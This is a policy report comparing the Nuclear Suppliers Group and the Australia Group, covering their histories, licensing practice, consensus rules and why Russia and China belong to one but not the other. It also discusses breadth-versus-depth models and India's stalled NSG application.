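# Russia and China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not the Australia Group: inclusive and like-minded export-control coalitions

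## How supplier groups work and which ones Russia and China belong to

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group are supplier groups, also called export-control regimes. Both are informal groups of exporting states that agree on what to control and how to license it, so that their companies do not help others build weapons of mass destruction. Each state applies the rules through its own law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials, equipment and technology, while the Australia Group covers chemicals, disease agents and the equipment for making them. Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the Australia Group.

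The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia and China, is an inclusive group that admits the major producers even when they are rivals. Neither country belongs to the Australia Group, a like-minded club that admits only states with similar security aims. Both groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia or China can therefore block a change to the nuclear rules. They have no say over the Australia Group's rules, but they have not promised to follow them either, and both have large chemical industries. The states that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China face a similar choice about whom to include.

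### Why exporters coordinate

When one state refuses an export, the buyer usually turns to another supplier, so the refusing state's company loses a sale and the weapons programme is delayed only a little. Western governments ran into this problem in 1984, after a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Several countries responded with export controls, but these differed from country to country, and buyers soon tried to get round them. According to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the United States started with five chemicals in April 1984 and added three in September, while other Western countries settled on four.

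Even when members follow common rules, buyers can still get equivalent goods from producers outside the group. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms, counts such outside supply as a reason not to control an item at all, as Brockmann explained in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (2019). The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal test for it.

One state, or a few, can stop a buyer by refusing to supply it if they control a chokepoint, a production step that very few firms or states can perform. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, used the word in 2026 to describe China's hold on critical minerals. A government can also try extraterritorial control, in which it claims the power to restrict sales by foreign firms from foreign soil, usually because the product uses its country's technology. There are few opportunities to use these methods against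 chemical weapons. GAO found in 1991 that precursors, the chemicals used to make weapon agents, and the equipment to process them were widely available on the world market, and concluded that controls needed international agreement.

Even coordinated controls will not stop a determined state with a modest industrial base, but Brockmann argues that they can expose procurement attempts, raise the cost of a weapons programme and give governments time to try other measures. The early record in chemicals was poor. By GAO's count, the number of countries with confirmed chemical warfare programmes rose from about five in 1984 to more than 20 in 1991. But this rise is weak evidence against a fuller system of controls, because as late as May 1989 the Australia Group's members had agreed to control exports of only nine of 50 known precursors to all destinations.

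### From licence application to refusal

Thiodiglycol is used to make ballpoint-pen ink, photographic developer and mustard gas. A company that wants to export it first checks the control list, which contains the goods, software and technology that members have agreed should need an export licence. The Australia Group keeps five such lists, covering chemical precursors, chemical plant and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens (Brockmann, *The Australia Group at 40*, 2025). Members write the lists into national law, and the European Union combines all the supplier groups' lists into one. Under catch-all controls, a government can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it suspects the item will be used for weapons.

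The company applies to its own government, which assesses the risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. In the US procedure that GAO described in 1991, for example, a computer compared each application with lists that officials had built from investigations and intelligence. A licensing officer checked the application against regulations and precedents and could refer it to other agencies. In a few cases, American officials abroad visited the buyer before approval. The computer check ran again just before the licence was issued.

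Most export applications succeed. From March 1989 to about the end of February 1991, the US Commerce Department approved 294 applications to export precursors, worth about $112 million. It refused none and returned ten without action, a category that includes applications withdrawn to avoid a refusal. Licensing also screens only the sellers who apply. In 1988 US customs officers seized 118 tons of a mustard-gas precursor on its way to Iran, but six earlier shipments, totaling 635 tons, had already reached Iran and Iraq.

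If the government refuses, it notifies the other members. The buyer may then approach a company in another member state. Under the no-undercut policy, members promise to consult the government that refused before approving the same sale. The second government must therefore ask about the refusal, which gives the first a chance to object, but it can still approve the sale. Wassenaar has a weaker rule, under which a member only has to inform the state that refused.

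The promise depends on members sending their notices. A 2002 report by the US audit office, cited by Brockmann, found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not share even basic information, and that some notices of refusal arrived late or not at all. Secure electronic systems have since fixed part of this problem. Delegates told Brockmann that political rivalry still affects what governments will share with the whole membership.

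*The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, describes these rules as only politically binding, which means they have no binding force in international law. Each state decides on its own licences. The Australia Group (2026) repeated in June that its participants keep sovereign control over licensing and determine the risks for themselves. A company that ships without a licence breaks its country's law. If a government grants a licence against the guidelines, it breaks a political commitment, but the other members have no court or penalty to enforce it.

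An adherent is a non-member that publicly commits to following a group's guidelines and lists but has no vote in the group. The Australia Group has three adherents: Kazakhstan (since 2015), Albania and Montenegro (both since 2025). Many other countries use the group's lists without declaring adherence.

### The four groups

Four supplier groups cover weapons and the goods that go into them. Their memberships overlap heavily. In 2019 Brockmann counted 30 states that belonged to all four, most of them Western and industrialised. Russia belongs to three of the groups and China to one.

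| Group | Founded | Participants | Scope | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 states | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology, and related dual-use items | Yes | Yes, since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the European Union | Items that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 states | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related items | Yes | No |
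| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Conventional arms and dual-use goods and technology | Yes | No |

Dual-use items are goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The figure for the missile regime comes from Brockmann and Héau and is for the end of 2023; the others date from 2025 or 2026. The nuclear group's members first met in November 1975, though some accounts date its founding to 1974, the year of the event that prompted it. Wassenaar succeeded CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Eastern bloc.

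### How the nuclear group came to include both

The nuclear rules grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in March 1970. Article III.2 bars parties from supplying states without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

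The treaty did not define the equipment. Fifteen actual or potential suppliers met in Vienna from 1971 under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger to agree on a definition, and they published their list in 1974, according to documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It was called the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards. The term now commonly refers to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of nuclear items whose export requires international safeguards in the receiving state. The Zangger Committee still exists, and Russia and China are both members.

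In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven major suppliers responded by meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The Soviet Union, whose place Russia later took, was therefore in the group from the start, even during the Cold War. An agreement without it would have left a large nuclear exporter free to offer easier terms. The suppliers agreed on guidelines in 1977, but the group then did little until 1991.

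Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the group. Iraq was a party to the treaty but had pursued the programme largely by importing dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover. At Warsaw in 1992 the members adopted a dual-use list of 67 categories, as described in NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which meant that a buyer had to accept international inspection of all its nuclear material. This went beyond Article III.2, which lets suppliers sell to a country outside the treaty even if it opens only the imported item and the material connected with it to inspectors.

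China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group much later. Kerr and Boese report in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that it applied on 26 January 2004, and they saw the bid as part of an effort to demonstrate its non-proliferation credentials. It was a member by the end of May. According to *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China then amended its nuclear export regulations to require full-scope safeguards. China has since used its membership to oppose India's admission.

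### How the Australia Group began without them

The Australia Group began with a narrower group of countries. In 1985 Australia proposed a meeting of the countries that already controlled exports of chemical weapon ingredients, so that they could align their licensing. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June. The United Nations investigation had traced Iraq's purchases to several Western states, and the first task was to close the gaps between Western controls, which did not require rival states to take part.

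Membership stayed Western for some years. In January 1989 a British minister described the group as "19 western countries" in Hansard's *Chemical Weapons Control*. The 20 members that GAO listed in 1991 were 14 NATO states plus Australia, Austria, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. Some members were worried about the Soviet Union and China. When the United States began to require licences for chemical manufacturing equipment in March 1991, both countries were among the 28 destinations covered. The following month, a senior State Department official told Congress of concern about China's control over its precursor exports.

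The Australia Group expanded after the Cold War, and from 1991 it also covered biological weapons. Five former members of the Warsaw Pact joined between 1991 and 1995, followed by Ukraine in 2005 and India in 2018, but Russia remained outside.

The Australia Group's work builds on two treaties, and Russia and China are parties to both. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, obliges each party to prevent transfers that might help anyone make or acquire biological weapons. Governments must decide for themselves which goods this covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is more specific. Article I forbids parties to assist anyone in activity that the convention prohibits, and Article VI requires them to ensure that nobody transfers toxic chemicals or precursors for such purposes. An annex restricts trade in the chemicals listed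 in the convention's schedules. The Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* presents export licensing as a way to meet these obligations. Russia and China therefore have treaty obligations of their own, but they have not undertaken to apply the group's longer lists or to consult its members before making a sale that those members have refused.

### Whether Russia or China tried to join

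China approached all three groups it does not belong to, most clearly the missile regime, to which it applied in 2004. The members met in Seoul that October and did not admit it. Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, citing a US official, reported that the members decided against China because of its alleged failure to meet the group's non-proliferation standards. SpaceNews described the outcome as a postponement, but added that the members avoided actively discussing the bid at their next annual meeting, in September 2005.

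Sources disagree about whether China applied to join the Australia Group. SIPRI wrote in 2026 that China had applied to the Australia Group, Wassenaar and the missile regime in the 2000s, and that the applications stalled over concern about its proliferation record. China's official accounts mention only one formal application besides the one to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2010), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that China applied to the missile regime and had contacts and consultations with the Australia Group and Wassenaar. A government white paper, reprinted by China Daily as *China's Export Controls* (2021), counts six rounds of consultation with the Australia Group and five of dialogue with Wassenaar.

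The Chinese version is probably more precise. Beijing openly acknowledged one failed application, so embarrassment would not explain silence about two others. A 2004 survey by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies likewise recorded consultations with the two groups but an application only to the missile regime. The accounts may also describe the same approach in different words, since the Australia Group asks for a formal application only after its members have agreed to consider one.

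China's interest has since faded. In a 2024 statement, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned "contact" with the three groups but no longer mentioned any application. The ministry also backed the view of many developing countries that universal, negotiated agreements are the best answer to proliferation.

The record on Russia is thinner. Soviet officials attended a conference on export controls with the Australia Group's members in London in December 1990. A contributor to the National Academies' *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994), apparently a Russian, wrote that "our country" took no official part in the group's work. IDSA (2008), an Indian defence institute, noted that Russia had by then joined every supplier group except the Australia Group. It is unclear whether Russia ever asked to join. Its admission now looks unlikely because in June 2026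 the group named Russia among the countries whose chemical and biological proliferation activities concern it, and Ukraine, as a member, could veto a Russian application.

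## Why a wider membership can weaken the rules, and when it does not

If the Australia Group admitted Russia or China, the new member could veto any later change to the group's lists. Political scientists treat this as a trade-off between breadth, or how many states take part in an agreement, and depth, or how much the agreement changes what they do. The usual argument is that broad agreements are shallow because reluctant states join only if the terms are easy. How well this applies to a supplier group depends on the voting rule, whether all members must accept the same obligations, and the supply available from outside the group.

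### The least willing member

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom set out a formal version of the argument in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Gilligan restates it in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) with an example of eleven states that pollute a shared body of water. The states range from state 1, which prefers the least pollution, to state 11, which prefers the most. The members of the agreement vote on a single pollution level that applies to each of them.

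Under majority voting, the level that the middle member prefers beats any other proposal, because that member and everyone on one side of it can outvote the rest. The middle member is state 6 if all eleven states join, but state 3 if only the five most willing join, which makes the rule much stricter. (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed a two-thirds majority, which Gilligan says does not change the point.) The smaller agreement is not necessarily better for the water, since the six states outside it go on polluting as they like. Still, the example is the basis for the common advice to start with the committed states and admit others only once they will accept a strict rule.

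Supplier groups decide by consensus instead. Suppose each state judges a proposal only by how close it comes to the level of strictness that state prefers, and the members start from a lax common rule and tighten it step by step. Every member agrees to each step until the rule reaches the level the least willing member prefers. That member then stops the tightening by objecting to the next step.

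| Members | Result under majority voting | Result under consensus |
|---|---|---|
| States 1 to 5 | State 3's level | State 5's level |
| States 1 to 5, plus state 11 | Between the levels of states 3 and 4 | State 11's level |
| All eleven states | State 6's level | State 11's level |

Under majority voting, the five willing states could admit state 11 without weakening the rule much. Under consensus, admitting state 11 alone weakens the rule as much as admitting all six reluctant states. The number of members matters much less than how far apart their aims are. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group have almost the same number of members.

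The effect of a new member also depends on the rules already in place, because members can use a veto to stop a rule from being loosened as well as to block a new one. If the five willing states had agreed on a strict rule before they admitted state 11, that state could not have loosened the rule without their consent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed roughly this order with China, which joined after the members had made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Admitting a reluctant state late therefore tends to leave the existing rules in place but make them hard to change. This still weakens a control list, because as technology changes, a list that members cannot update covers less and less of what a weapons programme needs.

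State 11 might also accept a stricter rule than it prefers if it gets something in return. The simple voting model leaves out such bargains, which are the starting point of Gilligan's reply.

### When obligations can differ

Gilligan asks why two states that are committed to clean water should pollute more because a third, less committed state joins them. The third state wants to keep its own pollution high, but it gains nothing from theirs. A treaty could set tight limits for the first two and a looser limit for the third, still below what it would otherwise pollute, and all three would be better off. In Gilligan's view, the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules comes from the assumption that every member must adopt an identical policy. Treaties can set different levels for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did. The identical-policy assumption also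 has the odd implication that states 1 and 2 in the five-state agreement above could pollute more than they did before and still comply.

To test the idea, Gilligan modelled the negotiation. One state proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a limit for each. If any invited state refuses, no treaty takes effect in that round, and chance picks the next proposer. Once everyone has agreed, members punish a cheat by returning to their old levels of pollution for a fixed period. Each state *i* has a preferred level *z* for its own pollution *x*, and would like everyone else's to be zero. Its payoff is

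U<sub>i</sub> = −(x<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>i</sub>)² − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> x<sub>j</sub>²

where the first term is the cost of moving away from its own preferred level and the second is the harm from everyone else's pollution.

In Gilligan's numerical example, four states prefer a level of 1 and the fifth, the reluctant one, prefers 2. State 1 makes the proposal.

| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with state 5 |
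|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| All five states | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

State 5 cuts its pollution by only a third, but its membership leads states 2, 3 and 4 to cut more than they would have without it. They benefit so much from state 5's reduction that they would sign even on harder terms, so the proposer asks more of them. State 1 relaxes its limit slightly, but total pollution is still more than a third lower than under the treaty without state 5.

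State 5 would rather stay outside, where its payoff is −0.55 instead of −0.74. It joins only because the model requires unanimity among the invited states, so its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for supplier groups because the Australia Group's founders went ahead without Russia or China.

A wider membership does not always weaken the rules, even when every member has the same obligations. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, modelled a leading state that asks every member for the same effort towards a shared benefit. They kept the combined size of five other states constant and changed how it was divided among them. When two of the five were tiny, each addition to the coalition lowered the effort that the leader could demand, from 14.47 with the two largest states to 13.89 with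 all five. When the smallest states were somewhat bigger, each addition raised it, from 10.45 to 14.88. Very small states caused the decline because their own contributions make so little difference to them that they prefer to let others do the work.

Russia and China are large producers, so this particular problem should not arise with them. But in Stone and colleagues' model, every state has the same interest in the shared benefit. The model leaves out rivals that may be reluctant because they want the benefit less or because they want good relations with the buyer.

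A founder can also treat states differently without putting them all in one agreement. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier point out that a single deal for everyone must be generous enough to attract the state that finds compliance most burdensome, so the founder gives all the others more than they need. Separate deals avoid this but take far more negotiating, since 100 countries form 4,950 pairs. Their solution is to offer common terms to most states, add tailored deals for those that find compliance harder, and exclude those that would require too much. Adherence falls between membership and exclusion, and states can choose it unilaterally, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence*. Because adherents have no veto, the group need not weaken its rules to suit them.

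### Whether a control list is an identical policy

A supplier group's members share a control list, but each decides for itself which licences to grant. The list therefore fits the assumption that all members adopt the same policy, while licensing is closer to Gilligan's model, in which some members may do more than others.

This makes it easier to agree on a long list. A government that does not much want to restrict an item can still agree to list it, because listing only obliges its companies to apply for a licence, and the government can approve most of the applications. The members still disagree, but the disagreement now shows up in their licensing decisions, which other members find harder to see than positions taken in negotiations. A long list can therefore make cooperation look deeper than it is.

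A condition of supply leaves members less room to differ than an addition to a control list does. A buyer either has full-scope safeguards or it does not, and a supplier that waives the requirement openly breaks the guidelines. The trade-off between breadth and depth should therefore be sharper for such conditions. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off exists where states must share one policy, as with the European Union's single currency, whose strict entry conditions can be read as an attempt to keep out states inclined to inflation.

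Differences between members also do more damage in export control than in Gilligan's pollution example. There, a state that cuts its pollution makes the water cleaner even if its neighbour pollutes heavily. In export control, refusing a sale can achieve nothing if another member makes the sale instead. Gilligan's payoff formula excludes this effect, since it gives no state a reason to do more of something because another does less.

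The Zangger Committee's members saw this problem early. They wanted to settle the conditions for nuclear exports "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to a document in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026). They wanted equal terms partly because unequal ones would have shifted business to the least strict supplier. The no-undercut policy addresses the same problem in individual sales.

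Gilligan's reply therefore works best for items that only one member can make, because no other member can supply them if that member refuses. When several members make an item, the group needs something close to a common policy in practice, and the supplier least willing to restrict exports again limits what the group can achieve.

### Evidence from treaties and trade

Environmental treaties give some indirect evidence on which obligations put states off. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared more than 200 global treaties by the number of countries that had ratified them. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference, and more countries ratified treaties that offered assistance or a procedure for settling disputes.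 A control list is a very specific obligation, so the first result suggests that long lists will put off some potential members. But these treaties were open to every state, and Bernauer and colleagues caution that governments may never manage to negotiate a treaty on the hardest problems.

A study of world trade deals more directly with consensus. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995, have both taken decisions by consensus. Gilligan cited the GATT as an agreement that involved no trade-off between breadth and depth at its creation, because the founders invited states widely and did not turn away protectionist ones such as India. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) accept that the GATT was both broad and deep at the start, and ask what happened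 as it grew.

They measured depth as the extra trade between two countries when both are members, and width as the number of members. Their main dataset has 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. They estimated a gravity model, the standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries. It controlled for lasting features of each pair, such as distance, and for anything about the importer or exporter in a given year, such as the size of its economy. They checked whether the effect of shared membership shrank as more countries joined.

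The effect on trade between members shrank in both institutions as membership grew. The GATT raised this trade by about 20 per cent in 1948, when it had ten members. By around 1964, when it had roughly 60, the effect was no longer statistically different from zero. The WTO's effect was almost 50 per cent when it began with 98 members, but was no longer statistically significant at about 148 members, a size the WTO reached by 2005. The WTO result is firmer. When Bearce and colleagues used a more demanding method that also kept pairs with little or no trade, they found the same decline in the WTO but no effect of the GATT at any size. With a less demanding method, the decline appeared in both, although the GATT's effect never vanished.

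They attribute the decline to the need for consensus. Members could not agree to ban other trade barriers, so governments that had cut tariffs could put up those barriers instead. Consensus also let a country that lost a GATT dispute block the ruling against it. Around 100 countries still agreed on stricter rules in the talks that created the WTO, but only after more than eight years and heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community.

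The study does not compare these institutions with similar ones that vote by majority, so it cannot show how much of the decline is due to consensus. It also counts every member equally. That is reasonable when any member can use a veto, but under consensus the least willing member sets the limit, and a larger membership matters mainly because it is more likely to include a very reluctant state. The figures are therefore of little use for comparing two supplier groups of nearly the same size.

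A shallow agreement can do more good than a deep one if more states join it. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model of climate agreements in which broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, deep ones. A group has to weigh the gain from including more states against the loss of strictness. In export control, the gain from including a producer depends on how much of the controlled trade it could supply if it stayed outside the group.

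### Adding outside supply

A simple model, made up for this report as an illustration, puts the two effects together. It compares an inclusive group with a like-minded club and uses four quantities:

- *D* is the share of sensitive items that a group can agree to control. It is *Dn* for the inclusive group and *Dc* for the club.
- *f* is the share of those items that the rivals can also make.
- *h* is the share of agreed controls that the rivals honour as members.
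- *g* is the share of the club's controls that the rivals apply voluntarily as outsiders.

The like-minded states apply every control they agree to. That is enough for the share of listed items that only they can make, which is 1 − *f*. For the remaining items, a control works only if the rivals apply it too. The share of all sensitive items under effective control is therefore

Inclusive group: *Dn*(1 − *f* + *fh*)

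Like-minded club: *Dc*(1 − *f* + *fg*)

Suppose the club can agree to control 90 per cent of sensitive items (*Dc* = 0.9) and the inclusive group only 50 per cent (*Dn* = 0.5). Suppose also that rivals honour 80 per cent of the controls they accept as members (*h* = 0.8). These numbers are not estimates for any real group.

| Share of items rivals can make (*f*) | Inclusive group | Club, rivals apply nothing (*g* = 0) | Club, rivals apply 40 per cent (*g* = 0.4) |
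|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 |

When rivals can make few of the items, the club does better because its list is longer. As *f* rises, the amount the club controls falls quickly, while the amount the inclusive group controls hardly changes. If the rivals apply nothing as outsiders, the two groups control the same amount at *f* = 0.5, and the inclusive group controls more above that. If the rivals voluntarily apply 40 per cent of the club's list, the two are equal only at about *f* = 0.91, so the club is the better choice unless the rivals can make nearly everything on the list.

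The general formula for the point of equality is

*f* = (*Dc* − *Dn*) / [*Dc*(1 − *g*) − *Dn*(1 − *h*)]

Voluntary adoption matters so much because the club gains it without shortening its list. As members, the rivals in this example would honour 80 per cent of a list covering half of all sensitive items, and so control 40 per cent of the sensitive items they can make. As outsiders applying 40 per cent of the club's longer list, they control almost as much, 36 per cent. If *g* rose above about 0.44, they would control more outside the group than inside it, and the club would do better than the wider group at every value of *f*. A rival's good record as a member is therefore not enough to justify admitting it. The members would also need to know what it would have done outside, so it is important to examine how Russia and China have actually behaved both as members and as outsiders.

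Gilligan's argument concerns *Dn*. Suppose that the freedom to license differently let the inclusive group agree to control 70 per cent of sensitive items instead of 50. With no voluntary adoption, the two designs would then be equal at about *f* = 0.26. Rivals might accept the longer list only because they meant to honour less of it. If *h* fell to 0.5 as a result, the two designs would be equal at about *f* = 0.36. This is still more favourable to the inclusive group than the original point of equality of 0.5, because the like-minded members would apply the longer list to their own exports, which helps even if the rivals do less.

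The model treats every item as equally important and all rivals as a single actor. It also leaves out shared intelligence, which could favour either design. Governments may tell each other more about suspicious buyers when no rival is a member, but a rival that joins may know about buyers nobody else is watching. Legitimacy probably favours the inclusive group, since countries in neither camp may be more willing to copy rules that Russia and China have also accepted. They can more easily dismiss a narrower group's rules as a Western attempt to hold back competitors.

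The share of items that rivals can make, *f*, will probably also change. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.7 with no voluntary adoption, the club's result would fall from 0.63 to 0.27, but the inclusive group's only from 0.47 to 0.43. Export controls may speed up this rise, because a state that cannot buy a product has more reason to learn to make it.

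## How the consensus rule works in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a mixed record of reaching consensus. Members have kept updating the control lists since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but they failed to agree on a public statement in 2022 and 2023, and no state has joined since 2013. This record only partly fits the view that the least willing member sets the limit under consensus, in which case the group should find it hard to change anything that Russia or China dislikes. In some of the longest disputes, neither Russia nor China was the main obstacle.

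### From technical proposal to national law

New control-list entries usually start with the Technical Experts Group, a body of nuclear scientists and practitioners that the members set up in 2013. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), it drafts entries for new equipment and materials and discusses dropping controls on items that have become too widely available to control. So the experts consider supply from outside the NSG, although the NSG has no formal test for it.

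The experts work on questions that the Consultative Group refers to them, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Organisation* page. In the Consultative Group, Vienna-based diplomats and officials from capitals meet at least twice a year to discuss possible changes to the lists and to the conditions of supply. It reports to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, which decides by consensus.

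The formal veto comes at the plenary, but an objection can end a proposal sooner. A government that opposes an idea in the Consultative Group can in practice keep it from going to the experts, or keep the experts' draft from going forward. Because meetings are confidential, early objections leave little public trace, and outsiders can count only the changes that members accepted. A government does not need expertise to object. Reitmann notes that some members send diplomats to the technical meetings and others do not attend regularly, yet each has the same veto at the plenary.

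Members can also decide between plenaries by "silent approval", in which a proposal passes unless a member objects. A US rule in the Federal Register (2014) put into law one change the group had adopted this way in December 2009. Members keep their veto under this procedure, but it is slightly harder to use because a government with only mild doubts has to speak up to stop the proposal.

After each plenary, the group publishes the agreed changes on its website. Every three years it sends the combined changes to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reproduces them for its member states as INFCIRC/254. The agency does not approve the content. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page, each government may decide whether to apply a change after the group publishes it each year or wait for the agency's version. The agency published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025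 together on 21 April 2026, so a government that waited would have applied a change from July 2023 almost three years later.

National procedures add further delay. The European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2024* records that the European Union added the 2023 changes to its control list in November 2024. The United States has sometimes been much slower. WTTL's *Commerce Control List Nuclear Suppliers Group Update* describes the US rule of August 2023 as revising five entries in the national list. That rule covered changes that members had agreed in 2019 and 2022, and the 2014 rule included changes from the 2005 plenary. No foreign government could veto any of these steps, so the consensus rule did not cause this part of the delay.

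### India's application

India applied for membership in May 2016 and was still seeking it ten years later. The members adopted a procedure at Lucerne in 1993 that requires them to reach consensus before inviting a new state. According to NTI, an observer also needs every member's agreement. A new member must also accept both the trigger-list and dual-use guidelines in full.

India had already promised in 2008 to follow the guidelines in return for an exemption from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, so membership would add little to its formal commitments. But it would give India a vote, and so a veto over later changes and later applicants.

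China has given two grounds for opposing India's admission: a member must be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the group should agree on a non-discriminatory formula for all states outside the treaty before it considers any one of them. India cannot meet the first condition without giving up its weapons, because the treaty recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The formula would also cover Pakistan, a close partner of China that applied a few days after India. If India entered first, it could veto Pakistan's application. China's stated principle and its interest in Pakistan lead to the same position, so its statements alone cannot show which matters more.

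Other governments besides China had reservations about India's entry. Press reports from the June 2016 plenary in Seoul named Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland, Turkey and Brazil among them, although the lists varied. Reitmann sets out the arguments members have made since. Supporters argue that India's entry would strengthen the non-proliferation system. Opponents reply that India follows the guidelines anyway, that a larger membership would make consensus harder, and that admitting a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would contradict the group's principles. Critics also point out that India has not fully separated its military and civilian nuclear facilities, and that nuclear material passes between them.

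The other three supplier groups admitted India within two years of its application to this one.

| Group | India's position | Is China a member? | Main treaty behind the group | Is India a party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Joined 2016 | No | None | – |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Joined 2017 | No | None | – |
| Australia Group | Joined 2018 | No | Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions | Yes, both |
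| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Applied 2016, not admitted | Yes | Non-Proliferation Treaty | No |

The comparison fits both explanations, China and the treaty, equally well, because the only group that includes China is also the only one built around a treaty that India rejects. Other evidence is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

The behaviour of the smaller objectors is the most useful evidence. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey belong to all four groups, and any of them could have kept India out of the other three, but they let it in. If the reports from Seoul are right, their doubts were about admitting India to a nuclear group, not about India in general. Pakistan's case also counts against China alone as the explanation. China is sympathetic to Pakistan's application, but it has failed too. Reitmann attributes the failure to similar concerns about the treaty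 and to Pakistan's own proliferation record.

Earlier admissions show that the treaty requirement was never absolute. France took part in the group from 1975 but joined the treaty only in 1992. Argentina joined the group in 1994, according to the group's own list, and the treaty in 1995. Brazil joined the group in 1996 and the treaty in 1998. But the treaty recognises France as a nuclear-weapon state, and Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons and had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. India would be the first member with nuclear weapons that the treaty does not recognise, so a formula that let it in would set a precedent that Pakistan could cite.

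India's position outside the treaty would probably have caused a long dispute even without China, but China's presence makes it much harder to end. Several of the smaller governments also resisted the 2008 exemption but gave way under American pressure, which is less likely to move China on a question that affects Pakistan. India still collects declarations of support, including one from the United States in 2023. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach", a phrase from the joint statement in India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Such declarations do little under a consensus rule because they come from governments that were not blocking India.

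Friendly governments also veto applicants. Italy reportedly held up India's entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2015 because of a dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing fishermen. India joined the following year, after the dispute eased.

### Plenaries without an agreed statement

The plenary used to end with a public statement that all members had approved. Brockmann and Héau report that members could not agree on one in 2022 or 2023. After the 2023 meeting in Buenos Aires, the incoming Brazilian chair could only post information on the chair's page on the group's website.

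The missile regime also failed to agree on a statement in both years. Russia belongs to that regime and China does not, so the dispute did not depend on China's presence. Brockmann and Héau describe a deep divide between Russia and most other members over the war in Ukraine. That divide is the most likely cause of the failures in both groups. They do not say which government rejected which words. Russia could have refused a text that mentioned the war, or Ukraine and its supporters could have refused one that left it out.

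It is unclear whether the members agreed on a statement in 2024. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), Argentina's ambassador reviewed that year's plenary for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference and mentioned technical decisions but no joint statement. In July 2025 South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, published the short *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which reports that members reaffirmed their commitment to the guidelines and "exchanged perspectives" on the geopolitical environment. It names no country of concern. The title suggests that South Africa was speaking as chair, in which case not every member would have had to approve the wording, but the text does not confirm this. The outcome of the 2026 plenary is also unclear.

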